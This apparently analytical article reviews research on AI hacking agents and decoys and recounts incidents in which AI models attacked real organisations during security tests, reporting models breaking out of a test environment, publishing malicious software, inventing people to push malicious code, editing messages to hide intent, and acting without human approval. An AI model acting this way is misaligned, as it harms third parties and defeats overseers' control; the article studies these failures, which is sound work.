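Unlike a harmless host, a decoy is designed to look vulnerable, so an agent that gets better at spotting signs of weakness can become more likely to attack decoys.

Suppose a defender replaces ten harmless machines on the earlier 1,000-host network with decoys that look exactly like vulnerable hosts. The original agent shortlists 90% of vulnerable hosts and 2% of harmless ones, while a better agent shortlists 99% and 1%.

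| | Original agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable hosts on the shortlist | 9 | 9.9 |
| Harmless hosts on the shortlist | 19.6 | 9.8 |
| Decoys on the shortlist | 9 | 9.9 |
| Share of the shortlist that is decoys | 24% | 33% |

The better agent has half as many harmless hosts on its list, but its next attack is more likely to land on a decoy.

A decoy can also cost far more than a harmless host, because touching it raises an alarm. If the first alarm ends the attack, and the agent works through its shortlist in random order, then

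average number of vulnerable hosts attacked before the alarm = v / (d + 1),

where v and d are the numbers of vulnerable hosts and decoys on the list. For the original agent this is 9/10, or about one host out of nine. The harmless hosts drop out of the formula, since they cost only time and money.

### Bait in a questionnaire

In June 2026, the security company Horizon3 published a study in which language models took decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human testers. The company's white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), based on a preprint by Prinos, Brush and Denton, summarises the method. Horizon3 sells automated attack testing, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

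The researchers tested 21 models on 174 snapshots of the kind of information an attacker collects, such as file listings and records of web traffic. Each snapshot could contain ordinary lines, real weaknesses and planted decoys. A model "took" a decoy if it marked that line for attack. The white paper reports 10,962 decisions, which is three per model for each snapshot.

hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered a single fixed prompt in one turn, with no tools and no memory. The models therefore attacked nothing, and the study measures their initial judgments. An agent in a real run could look more closely before it acted.

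The 37% figure for humans comes from an earlier study by Kahlhofer and colleagues, who gave a questionnaire called Honeyquest to 47 people. Horizon3 calls them red-teamers, meaning professionals who attack systems to test them. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes them as a mix of capture-the-flag (CTF) players and professionals, so 37% may not be the rate for experts.

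The models also found more of the real weaknesses, 77.6% against 44% for the human group, but they may have marked more lines of every kind. They marked decoys and real weaknesses at almost the same rate, which suggests that they barely distinguished between the two. The people did only slightly better, marking 37% of the decoys and 44% of the real weaknesses. The white paper doesn't give the share of ordinary lines the models marked, so we can't tell whether decoys attract them or they mark nearly everything.

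A model also faced no penalty for marking a line, so it had little reason to be selective. In Herley's terms, it could set a very low threshold without losing money on false leads.

In a Big Technology interview labelled as sponsored by Horizon3, the company's chief executive, Snehal Antani, said that AI will click on decoys 92% of the time. The study's average is lower, because 92% is the rate for the four most susceptible models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5), and the other 17 ranged from 61% to 87%. Antani is more cautious in The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, where he says that a capable attacker may still recognise the deception.

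The white paper concludes that more capable models are no better at resisting bait, but its own chart gives some reason to doubt this. The share of decoys taken fell from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Opus 4.8, and from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. Among the Kimi models it rose, from the lowest rate of all for Kimi K2 Thinking to one of the highest for the newer Kimi K2.5. The Claude Opus and GPT sequences are too short to establish a trend, but they are consistent with newer models slowly becoming more careful.

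The difference between the models' 78.5% and the humans' 37% also matters less to a defender who plants several decoys. With a single decoy, a human would escape notice 63% of the time and a model about 22%. With five decoys, if each encounter were independent, a human would avoid them all about 10% of the time and a model about 0.05%, so either attacker would probably set off an alarm.

### Suspicion without avoidance

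*Hacking the Hackers* reports that when models voiced suspicion that a target was a trap, they avoided it only 20% of the time and attacked it anyway 73.4% of the time. Antani told Big Technology that the figure was 92%, which doesn't match the white paper.

Models that mentioned a trap more often in their reasoning were no less likely to take the decoys. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and took 73% of the decoys. Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in 10% and took 68%. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was 0.08, close to zero.

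One explanation is that attacking a suspected decoy can be a reasonable gamble. A model that puts the chance of a trap at 60% should still attack if the penalty for getting caught is less than two-thirds of the value of a success. The questionnaire had no penalty for getting caught. Claude Opus 4.7 reasoned roughly this way about one piece of bait, which it called possibly a honeypot "but worth probing".

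This is only a partial defence, because the models could mark a line as a trap instead of a target. They seldom did, even when they had called the bait obvious in their reasoning.

The 73.4% may also include cases in which a model suspected one line and attacked another. In one of the white paper's examples, Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two lines as bait, then attacked a third that it failed to recognize as a decoy. Fixing that kind of failure requires a different remedy from stopping an agent that recognizes a trap and attacks it anyway.

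To separate these cases, researchers would have to ask the model how likely each line is to be a trap and tell it the penalty for touching a decoy. If the model gave a 95% chance of a trap, knew that an alarm would end the run, and attacked anyway, it would clearly not have acted on its stated belief.

### Decoys in live challenges

Agents take bait when they can act on it, but the results aren't always bad. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) built web-based CTF challenges and ran them with and without a trap. The traps included fake flags, misleading hints and pages that led nowhere. The real weakness and the way to exploit it stayed the same, so any consistent difference in results should come from the trap.

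The researchers report trap results for the five challenges, out of 11, that models solved most reliably. They tested three models against 14 traps, one at a time, with five runs for each combination. In the table, an agent took the bait if it made at least one request to a decoy.

| Model | Solved without a trap | Solved with a trap | Runs that took the bait | Solved after taking it | Solved without taking it |
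|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 96% | 86% | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 88% | 83% | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 76% | 48% | 47% | 28% | 65% |

The "solved with a trap" column is calculated from the three columns to its right.

DeepSeek-V4 Flash fell for decoys most often but solved just as many challenges when it did. GPT-OSS 120B fell for them less often but did much worse, probably because it stayed on them longer. It typically spent about 14 steps on decoys, while the other two agents spent about four. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that robustness depends less on avoiding decoys than on leaving them quickly.

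The drop from 65% to 28% probably overstates the harm to GPT-OSS 120B, because an agent that is already stuck explores more and is more likely to run into a decoy. Comparing with trap-free runs avoids this problem and shows a drop from 76% to 48%.

Decoys slowed agents more often than they stopped them. Agents that still captured the flag typically needed about 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. In one challenge that Gemma normally solved in about ten turns, a false error page added 39 more, but Gemma still solved it every time. With a tighter budget, some of these slower runs would have failed.

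Golinelli and colleagues didn't add harmless text of the same length for comparison, so part of the extra effort could come from having more to read, though they expect this part to be small. They ran each combination only five times and did no significance tests. To limit costs, they tested GPT-5 on only the five most damaging traps, and it also succeeded less often when these were present.

In both the academic work and Horizon3's, agents often engaged with bait, although the rates of 39% to 57% are lower than 78.5%. The rates can't be compared directly, because an agent that solves a challenge quickly may never come across the decoy, whereas every model in the questionnaire was shown it.

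Position also mattered in a smaller experiment. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) put decoys next to a real weakness, a leaked key that gave access to protected records. In both runs with decoys, a small language model found the real key, copied the records and never touched a decoy. Two runs prove little, but they show that an agent with a working route doesn't need to explore.

Ghifiardi then ran another small model 20 times under each of three conditions. With the leak in place, the agent stole the records in all 20 runs. With the leak closed, it never stole them. With the leak closed and a fake key where the real one had been, it again never stole the records, but in 19 runs it used the fake key and the system cut it off.

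Ghifiardi concludes that closing the leak prevented the theft and the decoy only detected it. That is true of these runs, but the experiment couldn't have shown whether the decoy also prevents theft, because closing the leak had already reduced thefts to zero. Testing that would require a network that still has a weakness to exploit, as most real ones do.

The study also found that decoys can catch legitimate AI agents. In one run, an agent with legitimate access already had the right key, but it used a planted key it had found and lost its access. Defenders usually treat any contact with a decoy as a sign of an intruder because honest users have no reason to touch one. That assumption becomes less reliable as companies give AI agents legitimate work on their networks.

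### Warnings and excessive suspicion

None of these agents was told that it might meet decoys. A real attacker could warn an agent in its instructions, but studies have produced conflicting results on whether this would help.

Researchers had already tested decoys on human attackers. In the Tularosa study, described by Cordeiro and colleagues, 130 professional red-teamers attacked networks with and without decoys. Those who were told that deception might be present made less progress and worked harder, even when they couldn't identify the decoys.

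Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for cloud systems, ran a similar test with ten AI models. According to hrbrmstr, telling the agents that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success, including a large drop for Claude Opus 4.7. hrbrmstr notes that this seems to conflict with Horizon3's study, in which suspicion made little difference. However, the agents in Tracebit's test were carrying out real attacks, where caution takes time and can lead an agent to skip a real opening.

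Briefing agents about deception appears to help the attacker. Cordeiro and colleagues found that it raised correct identification of decoys from 19% to 97%, while false alarms on a real service stayed at 0.7%. This gives defenders less reason to expect that decoys will keep working just because language models are gullible.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents CHeaT, a set of defences designed to exploit weaknesses of language models, such as biases and limited memory. The defences disguise real assets, plant fake credentials and trap agents in loops. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, they protected all 11 CTF machines on which the researchers tested them. But the attacking agents had no special preparation for recognising deception, so the result doesn't show how well the defences would work against agents that did.

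Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) later tested traps of this more aggressive kind. Seven models attacked a cloud system in 773 runs of up to two hours each. The agents started with limited permissions and tried to reach nine objectives, such as gaining access to protected data. Every run included ordinary decoys. Tracebit then added nine traps, one at a time and all together.

| | Ordinary decoys only | With all nine traps added |
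|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached at least one objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Average objectives per run, all models | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Average objectives per run, GPT-6 Astra | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Average length of a run, GPT-6 Astra | 9 minutes | 81 minutes |
| Average model cost of a run, GPT-6 Astra | $5.55 | $21.77 |

Ordinary decoys did almost nothing to stop these agents, since all but one of the runs in the first column succeeded. The decoys could still have warned a defender, but nobody was there to respond. Ghifiardi's trial was similar in that decoys detected the attacker but something else had to stop it.

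The added traps hindered Tracebit's agents, which contradicts Horizon3's finding that decoys no longer divert attackers from real targets. In the Honeyquest study of humans, decoys reduced the chance of finding a real weakness by about 22%, but Horizon3 found no such effect for models. Horizon3 attributes this to an AI attacker's ability to pursue the bait and the real target in parallel. However, its models only had to mark the bait line and the real one in a single answer, while Tracebit's agents had a two-hour limit, so time spent on a trap left less time for everything else.

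The most revealing trap was a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. With this trap alone, four of the models succeeded in 2 out of 40 runs, down from 39 out of 40. Some agents believed the report and left exploitable targets alone. A test that rewards agents only for avoiding decoys would score this as good judgement. As with screening for weaknesses, agents can make two kinds of error, attacking decoys and ignoring real targets, so a study needs both decoys and real targets to measure how often each occurs.

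GPT-6 Astra did much better than the other models, reaching an objective in 8 of its 10 runs with all the traps in place. Claude Opus managed 3, GLM 2, and the other four models none. Tracebit acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive. Even with the traps, Astra's runs cost about $20 per objective, which would hardly deter a serious attacker. The delay the traps cause could matter more, if someone answered the alarm in the meantime. After five minutes, agents had reached an objective in 41 of the 71 runs with ordinary decoys and in none of the 70 with all the traps.

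Tracebit tested its own products on a system it built, and no outside group has repeated the trial. Each model had only about ten runs in each condition, but the fall from 70 successes to 13 is far too large to be chance. The company also excluded refusals and technical failures instead of counting them as successful defences.

### Choosing among twenty hosts

Xie and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University come closer to testing how an agent chooses which machines to attack. Their test network had eight honeypots and 12 vulnerable hosts. The attacker was CAI, the hacking agent from the PACEbench comparison, running OpenAI's January 2025 model o3-mini.

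The researchers wanted to know how an attacker with a fixed budget should divide it among the hosts. In their policy, detectors scored each host for signs of deception before and after entry, and the agent used the scores to decide where to go next and when to leave. They compared this with splitting the budget equally among the hosts and with choosing hosts at random. Each policy had three runs at each budget. The table shows the average number of real hosts that the agent broke into and confirmed as genuine:

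| Budget | Using decoy evidence | Equal split | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $2 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| $3 | 2.33 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| $4 | 2.66 | 2.33 | 1.66 |
| $5 | 3.66 | 3.00 | 2.33 |

With $1, the agent could barely afford to break into one host, so the choice of policy made no difference. The advantage appeared as the budget grew, but it rests on small numbers. At $5, the three policies confirmed 11, 9 and 7 hosts over three runs. Over all 15 runs, the totals were 31, 25 and 22.

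The policy's advantage did not come mainly from spending less on decoys. With a $5 budget, it spent $0.18 per run on them, compared with $0.23 for the equal split and $0.20 for random choice. That saving of $0.02 to $0.05 can't pay for an extra host, since each confirmed host cost about $1.37.

Xie and colleagues also removed one part of the policy at a time, with the budget still at $5. The results suggest that most of the gain came from discouraging the agent from spending more and more on the same host. Without that part, the agent confirmed only 0.33 hosts instead of 3.66, far fewer than with random choice. It never reached a decoy in those runs, apparently because it used up its money on the first few hosts it tried. Without the check after entry, it confirmed 2.66 hosts. Without the check before entry, it confirmed 3.33, although it spent more than three times as much on decoys as with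 the full policy.

Persisting too long therefore hurt the agent's results more here than falling for decoys. The agent could break into at most four of the 12 vulnerable hosts, so it gained no more from attacking the other eight than from attacking harmless ones. With a stronger model, more of those eight would have been worth the money to attack, so moving on might have helped less.

The clearest evidence that decoys mislead a search for weaknesses is that ranking hosts by the severity of their apparent vulnerabilities did worse than random order. Among the hosts that passed the first check, the severity ranking put an average of 1.88 real hosts in the top three, compared with 2.25 for random order, and 3.00 in the top five, compared with 3.75. The decoys appeared to have serious flaws, so an agent that tried the most serious flaw first would have met more decoys than one that ignored severity.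 The test had few hosts, so the size of this effect could easily differ on another network.

The check before entry caught half of the decoys and rejected no real hosts. The check after entry made no mistakes on the 16 hosts where the researchers tried it, but they had set the network's rules so that real hosts and decoys behaved differently at that stage. The result shows that the agent could use a reliable signal, but it is little evidence of how often a real network would have one.

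Touching a decoy also carried no penalty beyond the money spent. At $5, the policy still attacked 58% of the decoys that had passed its first check. If a single alarm had ended the run, the agent would often have lost its remaining budget, and a more cautious policy might have won.

Xie and colleagues left harmless hosts out of the test, relying on their estimate that screening 1,000 of them would cost $2 to $3. That is 40% to 60% of the largest budget they tested, $5, and at least twice the smallest. After paying for the screening, an agent with $5 would have $2 to $3 left. At those budgets, the policy confirmed between 1.33 and 2.33 hosts, compared with 3.66 at $5. Any time spent on false leads among the 1,000 would reduce the number further.

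## Evidence from real networks

A working organisation's network contains many harmless machines, in a proportion that no experimenter has set. Researchers seldom test agents on these networks because heavy scans can overload services people depend on and careless attacks can destroy their data.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on the computer science networks of a large research university. In 2026, agents accidentally attacked real organisations during tests meant for simulated targets.

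### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

Lin and colleagues report that the university network had about 8,000 hosts in 12 segments. The ranges in the agents' instructions contain 7,968 addresses in total, so the 8,000 figure is probably a count of addresses, some of which may have had no machine behind them. Most of the machines ran Unix-like systems. The university scanned for weaknesses every month and set deadlines for fixing them. The researchers neither added nor removed hosts.

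Ten professional testers took part for $2,000 each. They had access for four days and worked for up to ten hours. The researchers also ran six existing agent set-ups and two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS. The testers and agents all worked from the same kind of virtual machine.

In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a list of tasks and assigns them to sub-agents. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS reports it. If the supervisor ends its work before time runs out, the software summarises the work so far and starts a new session. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other rotated among five supervising models and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Each ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten hours.

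Each valid finding earned points for how hard the weakness was to detect (D, from 1 to 10), how hard it was to exploit (E, from 1 to 10), and how severe it was (W, from 1 to 8).

points = D + E + W if the tester exploited the weakness

points = D − 0.2E + W if the tester only confirmed it

| Participant | Rank of 15 | Valid reports | False or duplicate reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 0 | 111.4 |
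| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | 9 | 2 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 8 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Average professional | – | 6.9 | 0.2 | 61.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 3 | 0 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 4 | 3 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 4 | 1 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. This result doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since that version also ranked second on severity alone and third on both difficulty and the number of valid reports.

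The formula mattered more for the professional who came fourth. This person had as many valid reports as the winner and the highest severity score, but the published figures imply that they exploited only two or three of the 13 weaknesses they reported. An organisation that wanted a list of weaknesses to fix might have preferred this professional's to ARTEMIS's.

This formula does not penalize false reports. The ten professionals made 71 reports, of which one was false and one was a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS made 22, of which six were false and one was a duplicate. In one case, ARTEMIS reported logging in to a machine that had rejected its password and sent it back to the login page. A penalty of only three points per false report would have moved the better version from second place to third.

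In their abstract, Lin and colleagues compare the $18 hourly cost of the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. That version came seventh and scored below the average professional, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour. Over ten hours, the cost per valid report was roughly $30 for the GPT-5 version, $66 for the second-placed version and $87 for professionals at $60 an hour. The agents' figures cover only the fees for using the models. A member of the research team also watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and a company that did the same would pay considerably more.

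Luck could easily have changed the ranking, because each version of ARTEMIS had only one scored run. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small for adequate statistical tests. The winning professional also had a head start, having studied the network before the official start, and ARTEMIS might have come first otherwise. But an appendix mentions that the researchers designed a second version of ARTEMIS after analysing how one of the professionals worked. If they scored that version, the agent had an advantage too.

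Ten hours is short for a penetration test, since most last one or two weeks. The IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The study therefore shows what agents can find on a real network when defenders let them continue.

### Following up leads

The professionals and the agents both began by scanning the network to list its machines and services. The professionals then ran automated tools to look for known weaknesses and checked the results by hand, though according to Lin and colleagues, the weaker professionals skipped the checks and so missed openings.

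ARTEMIS could follow several leads at once. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately assigned a sub-agent to investigate. It had about three sub-agents running on average and eight at most. Human testers had to put some leads aside. One professional noted a directory server to investigate later but never went back to it, although other participants reported a weakness there.

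But ARTEMIS tended to report the first thing it found on a host and then move on. Eight of the ten professionals discovered that they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control device. ARTEMIS examined the same kind of device but reported only some minor faults in its settings before leaving. It left a vulnerable host because it had already found something, whereas the agent in the five-machine example gave up on one because an attack failed.

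ARTEMIS also works through text commands and struggled with the device's graphical interface. But working through text helped it with one old server. Modern browsers would not open the server's control page, so the professionals gave up on it, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in without a browser.

Lin and colleagues then tested whether hints would help the GPT-5 version find four weaknesses it had missed. The hints had five levels of detail, and each trial lasted up to two hours. It found three of the four weaknesses with the most detailed hint, and one when told only which host to examine.

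This is close to an experiment that the studies of search and exploitation lack, in which researchers tell the agent only which host is vulnerable. In the eight trials with the least informative hints, ARTEMIS submitted 20 findings but found the intended weakness in only one trial. If it had missed these weaknesses mainly by choosing the wrong hosts, naming the host should have helped more. Most of its difficulty seems to have been in recognising the important weakness on a host it was already examining.

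The evidence is thin, because the researchers made only one attempt at each combination and chose weaknesses that the agent had already missed. Their table also shows that ARTEMIS found the remote-control weakness when given only the host's name, but their text contradicts this. If the text is right, ARTEMIS found none of the four weaknesses from the host's name alone.

The other agents mostly stopped too soon. Codex declared itself finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo never got past early reconnaissance. ARTEMIS used some of the same models without refusals, so the refusals depended partly on the software and instructions around the model.

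A test on single targets would not have predicted these differences. On the CTF tasks in Cybench, GPT-5 performed nearly the same in ARTEMIS (48.6% solved) as in CyAgent (45.9%). On the university network, it scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. In a CTF task, an agent knows it is done when it finds the flag, but on a live network it has to decide whether anything is left to find. If it decides to stop, ARTEMIS's software overrides that decision by starting another session.

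### Why missed weaknesses can't be counted

The share of vulnerable machines on the university network is more realistic than the share in any benchmark because nobody chose it. The professionals found 49 different weaknesses. If each was on a separate host, they affected about 0.6% of the addresses, close to the 1% assumed for the earlier network of 1,000 hosts. The comparison is rough because one host can have several weaknesses and one weakness can affect many hosts.

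The university also had no complete list of its weaknesses. Without one, nobody can tell how many weaknesses an agent with nine valid findings on a live network has missed. In PACEbench, Liu and colleagues know that an agent with five of the 19 flags has missed 14.

The professionals' results suggest that many weaknesses remained undiscovered. Their 69 valid reports covered 49 weaknesses. Eight people found the most common one and six found the next, so at least 39 of the 49 must have been found by only one person each. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard method for data in which most items appear only once, puts the chance that the next valid report would have revealed a new weakness at more than half.

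It is therefore impossible to calculate the earlier formula's s, the share of vulnerable hosts that an agent catches, or f, the share of harmless hosts that it mistakes for vulnerable ones. Counting ARTEMIS's false reports would understate f, because its checking module discarded findings that it couldn't reproduce, even though they had already used time and money.

Researchers can still compare participants, check every report, and see whether anyone attacked a machine outside the agreed scope. Lin and colleagues saw no such attacks. Their instructions listed the permitted address ranges and prohibited everything else.

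### Four incidents at Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and reports three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

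That is about 1 run in 23,500. The risk in a run with internet access may have been much higher, since many of the 141,006 runs probably had none. The search also missed some records. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and reported that a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious.

All four incidents happened in CTF challenges from the same outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake meant they could reach the internet. Anthropic did not specify in any of the instructions which systems were in scope.

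| Model | What happened in the test | What the model attacked outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It failed to find the flag on its assigned target | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It chose a plan that relied on a public software library | Systems that installed the malicious software it published there, and a security company's database |
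| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | A company whose machine had a nearby network address |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It cut off its own target by accident, and the command to quit didn't work | An unrelated third party's machine |

In three of the four incidents, the model lost its target or failed to break into it, then looked for another. A player in a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest can assume that a flag exists somewhere, and these models acted as if that were also true of machines nobody had assigned to them. The internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 potential targets and broke into one.

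The harm was real but limited. In the most serious data breach, Opus 4.7 gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. The library removed the software that Mythos 5 had published within an hour of its release, but it had already run on 15 outside systems. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach by July had not noticed the attacks. None of the three incidents described in July required a sophisticated attack.

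### Mistaken identity or disregard of limits

An agent may attack an out-of-scope machine because it mistakes the machine for part of the test (*mistaken identity*), or despite having good reason to think the machine is off limits (*disregard of limits*). Clearer information about the target should prevent attacks caused by mistaken identity but may not prevent those caused by disregard of limits.

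In an experiment, Anthropic took the records of three incidents, changed what the model had just read or thought, and let it continue many times from that point.

| Model | Change to the record | Share of reruns in which it went on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the target that access was not permitted | 23% |
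| Opus 4.7 | Instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | Thought inserted that the target was real | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger evidence that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Flat statement that the system was real | 0% |

The percentages are comparable only within each model, because Anthropic counted different actions in each case.

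Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but treated it as a willing participant, because the name matched and the machine was reachable from the exercise. Proof that the company was real therefore made no difference, while signs that it had not given permission stopped most of the attacks. These results support mistaken identity as the explanation, but the model was careless, since it questioned its permission in only 1.5% of reruns, yet answered that it had none whenever Anthropic asked who had granted it.

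The early version of Opus 4.6 also seems to have mistaken its target. It described the attacked machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its recorded thoughts, and it had tried to quit eight times. But a few times it considered that the machines might be unrelated to its task, and it carried on regardless. Anthropic has studied this case less closely and has run no comparable experiment on it.

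The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that this internet was an elaborate copy. It assumed the neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets. When it later recognised a real company, it stopped. Although this too looks like mistaken identity, the model was biased towards the answer that let it continue. It judged that 31% of the evidence pointed to a real internet, while a fresh copy of the same model, shown the items one at a time, judged that 66% did.

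In July, Anthropic cited this model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. The reruns weaken that argument, because the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of them. When Anthropic told the model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, the model did so in every rerun within four steps of losing its target.

The evidence that a model disregarded limits is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that it was probably in a simulation. Stronger evidence of a real internet, introduced at the point where it settled on its plan, raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it attacked just as often. If it had attacked because it believed everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have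 reduced the attacks.

Even so, when Mythos 5 was told explicitly that the system was real, it abandoned its original route every time, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. It seems to have used any remaining doubt as a reason to continue. Limits that it had accepted also soon had less effect on its behavior. It stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier.

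Anthropic changed its view between the two accounts. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness.

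The September account is more convincing because Anthropic tested the models' explanations instead of accepting them. But Anthropic was investigating its own products, relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results, and started each rerun partway through an attack. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to conduct a separate investigation.

### AISI's incident

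At Anthropic, nobody had told the models which machines were off limits. AISI gave clearer instructions, but some agents still went outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges in July 2026. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 in which AISI tested Mythos 5 (21%), and the other was among the 35 in which it tested GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

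In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. The programmer Simon Willison therefore called the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". Internet access explains how the agents could attack outsiders, but not why they did so in only ten of the 122 runs.

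According to OpenAI's account of the incident, the instructions listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope. An agent that had read them had little reason to mistake a public software project for one of its assigned networks. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. An agent that believed this and continued had put the task ahead of the limits. AISI adds that agents did the same in other runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

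This evidence fits the explanation that the agents disregarded their limits better than the explanation that they mistook what their targets were. But AISI had not explicitly told the agents to leave the open internet alone or to avoid deceiving people, so an agent might have taken the list of excluded systems as complete. AISI also can't yet say to what extent the agents thought they were in a fictional scenario. The agent edited messages to look harmless, which suggests that it expected someone to object, but it might have expected a simulated maintainer to object too.

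The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain as mistaken identity, because OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw before they reached the company. According to METR's August 2026 report on the agents' behaviour, they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, which suggests they were not simply looking for their assigned target in the wrong place.

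### Simulated outsiders

Researchers can study this behaviour without endangering anyone by also simulating the systems and people outside the task's scope. Anthropic built CTF tasks that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope, and ran them on a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

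These rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test, because another AI model adjusted each scenario to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly said that at least part of its surroundings was fake. The results show that the newer models are less willing to leave the scope under these conditions, but not how often any of the models would do so if it believed the victims were real.

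AISI ran its own simulation with newer OpenAI models, again with the safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, versus 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these attacks, which tampered with software that other people rely on.

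The figures appear to contradict OpenAI's description of Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results show.

Both findings could be true. Most coding tasks give a model no reason to attack anyone, while a hacking test requires it to attack something and depends on it to stay within the boundary. A model could therefore behave better on coding tasks and worse on hacking tests.

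AISI's percentages also combine willingness with skill, because they count only completed attacks. The figures would be the same if both models had tried in 35% of runs, with Astra succeeding in 83% of its attempts and Sol in 18%. Astra did much better on AISI's hardened company network, so skill could explain a good part of the gap. Only a count of all attempts, including failed ones, would show whether Astra was more willing to leave the scope.

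Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports, citing OpenAI's documentation, that in independent tests Astra sometimes requested permission, received no approval from a human and went ahead anyway. This is hard to explain by skill or mistaken identity, because the requests suggest that Astra had at least recognised that it might need permission.

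## How to design and read such a test

Matched pairs, like BN_1 and BK in PACEbench, are the most direct way to measure how much harmless hosts hinder an agent. That pair adds only two harmless hosts, and its published results lack exact flag counts. A better experiment would use larger networks and many pairs.

### Adding harmless hosts step by step

Suppose a test network has three vulnerable hosts, each with its own flag. The researchers build four versions of it, with 0, 3, 12 and 27 harmless hosts, and keep the vulnerable hosts identical in all four. They then run the agent under two budget rules:

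| Harmless hosts | All hosts | Budget fixed in total | Budget fixed per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | $15 | $15 |
| 3 | 6 | $15 | $30 |
| 12 | 15 | $15 | $75 |
| 27 | 30 | $15 | $150 |

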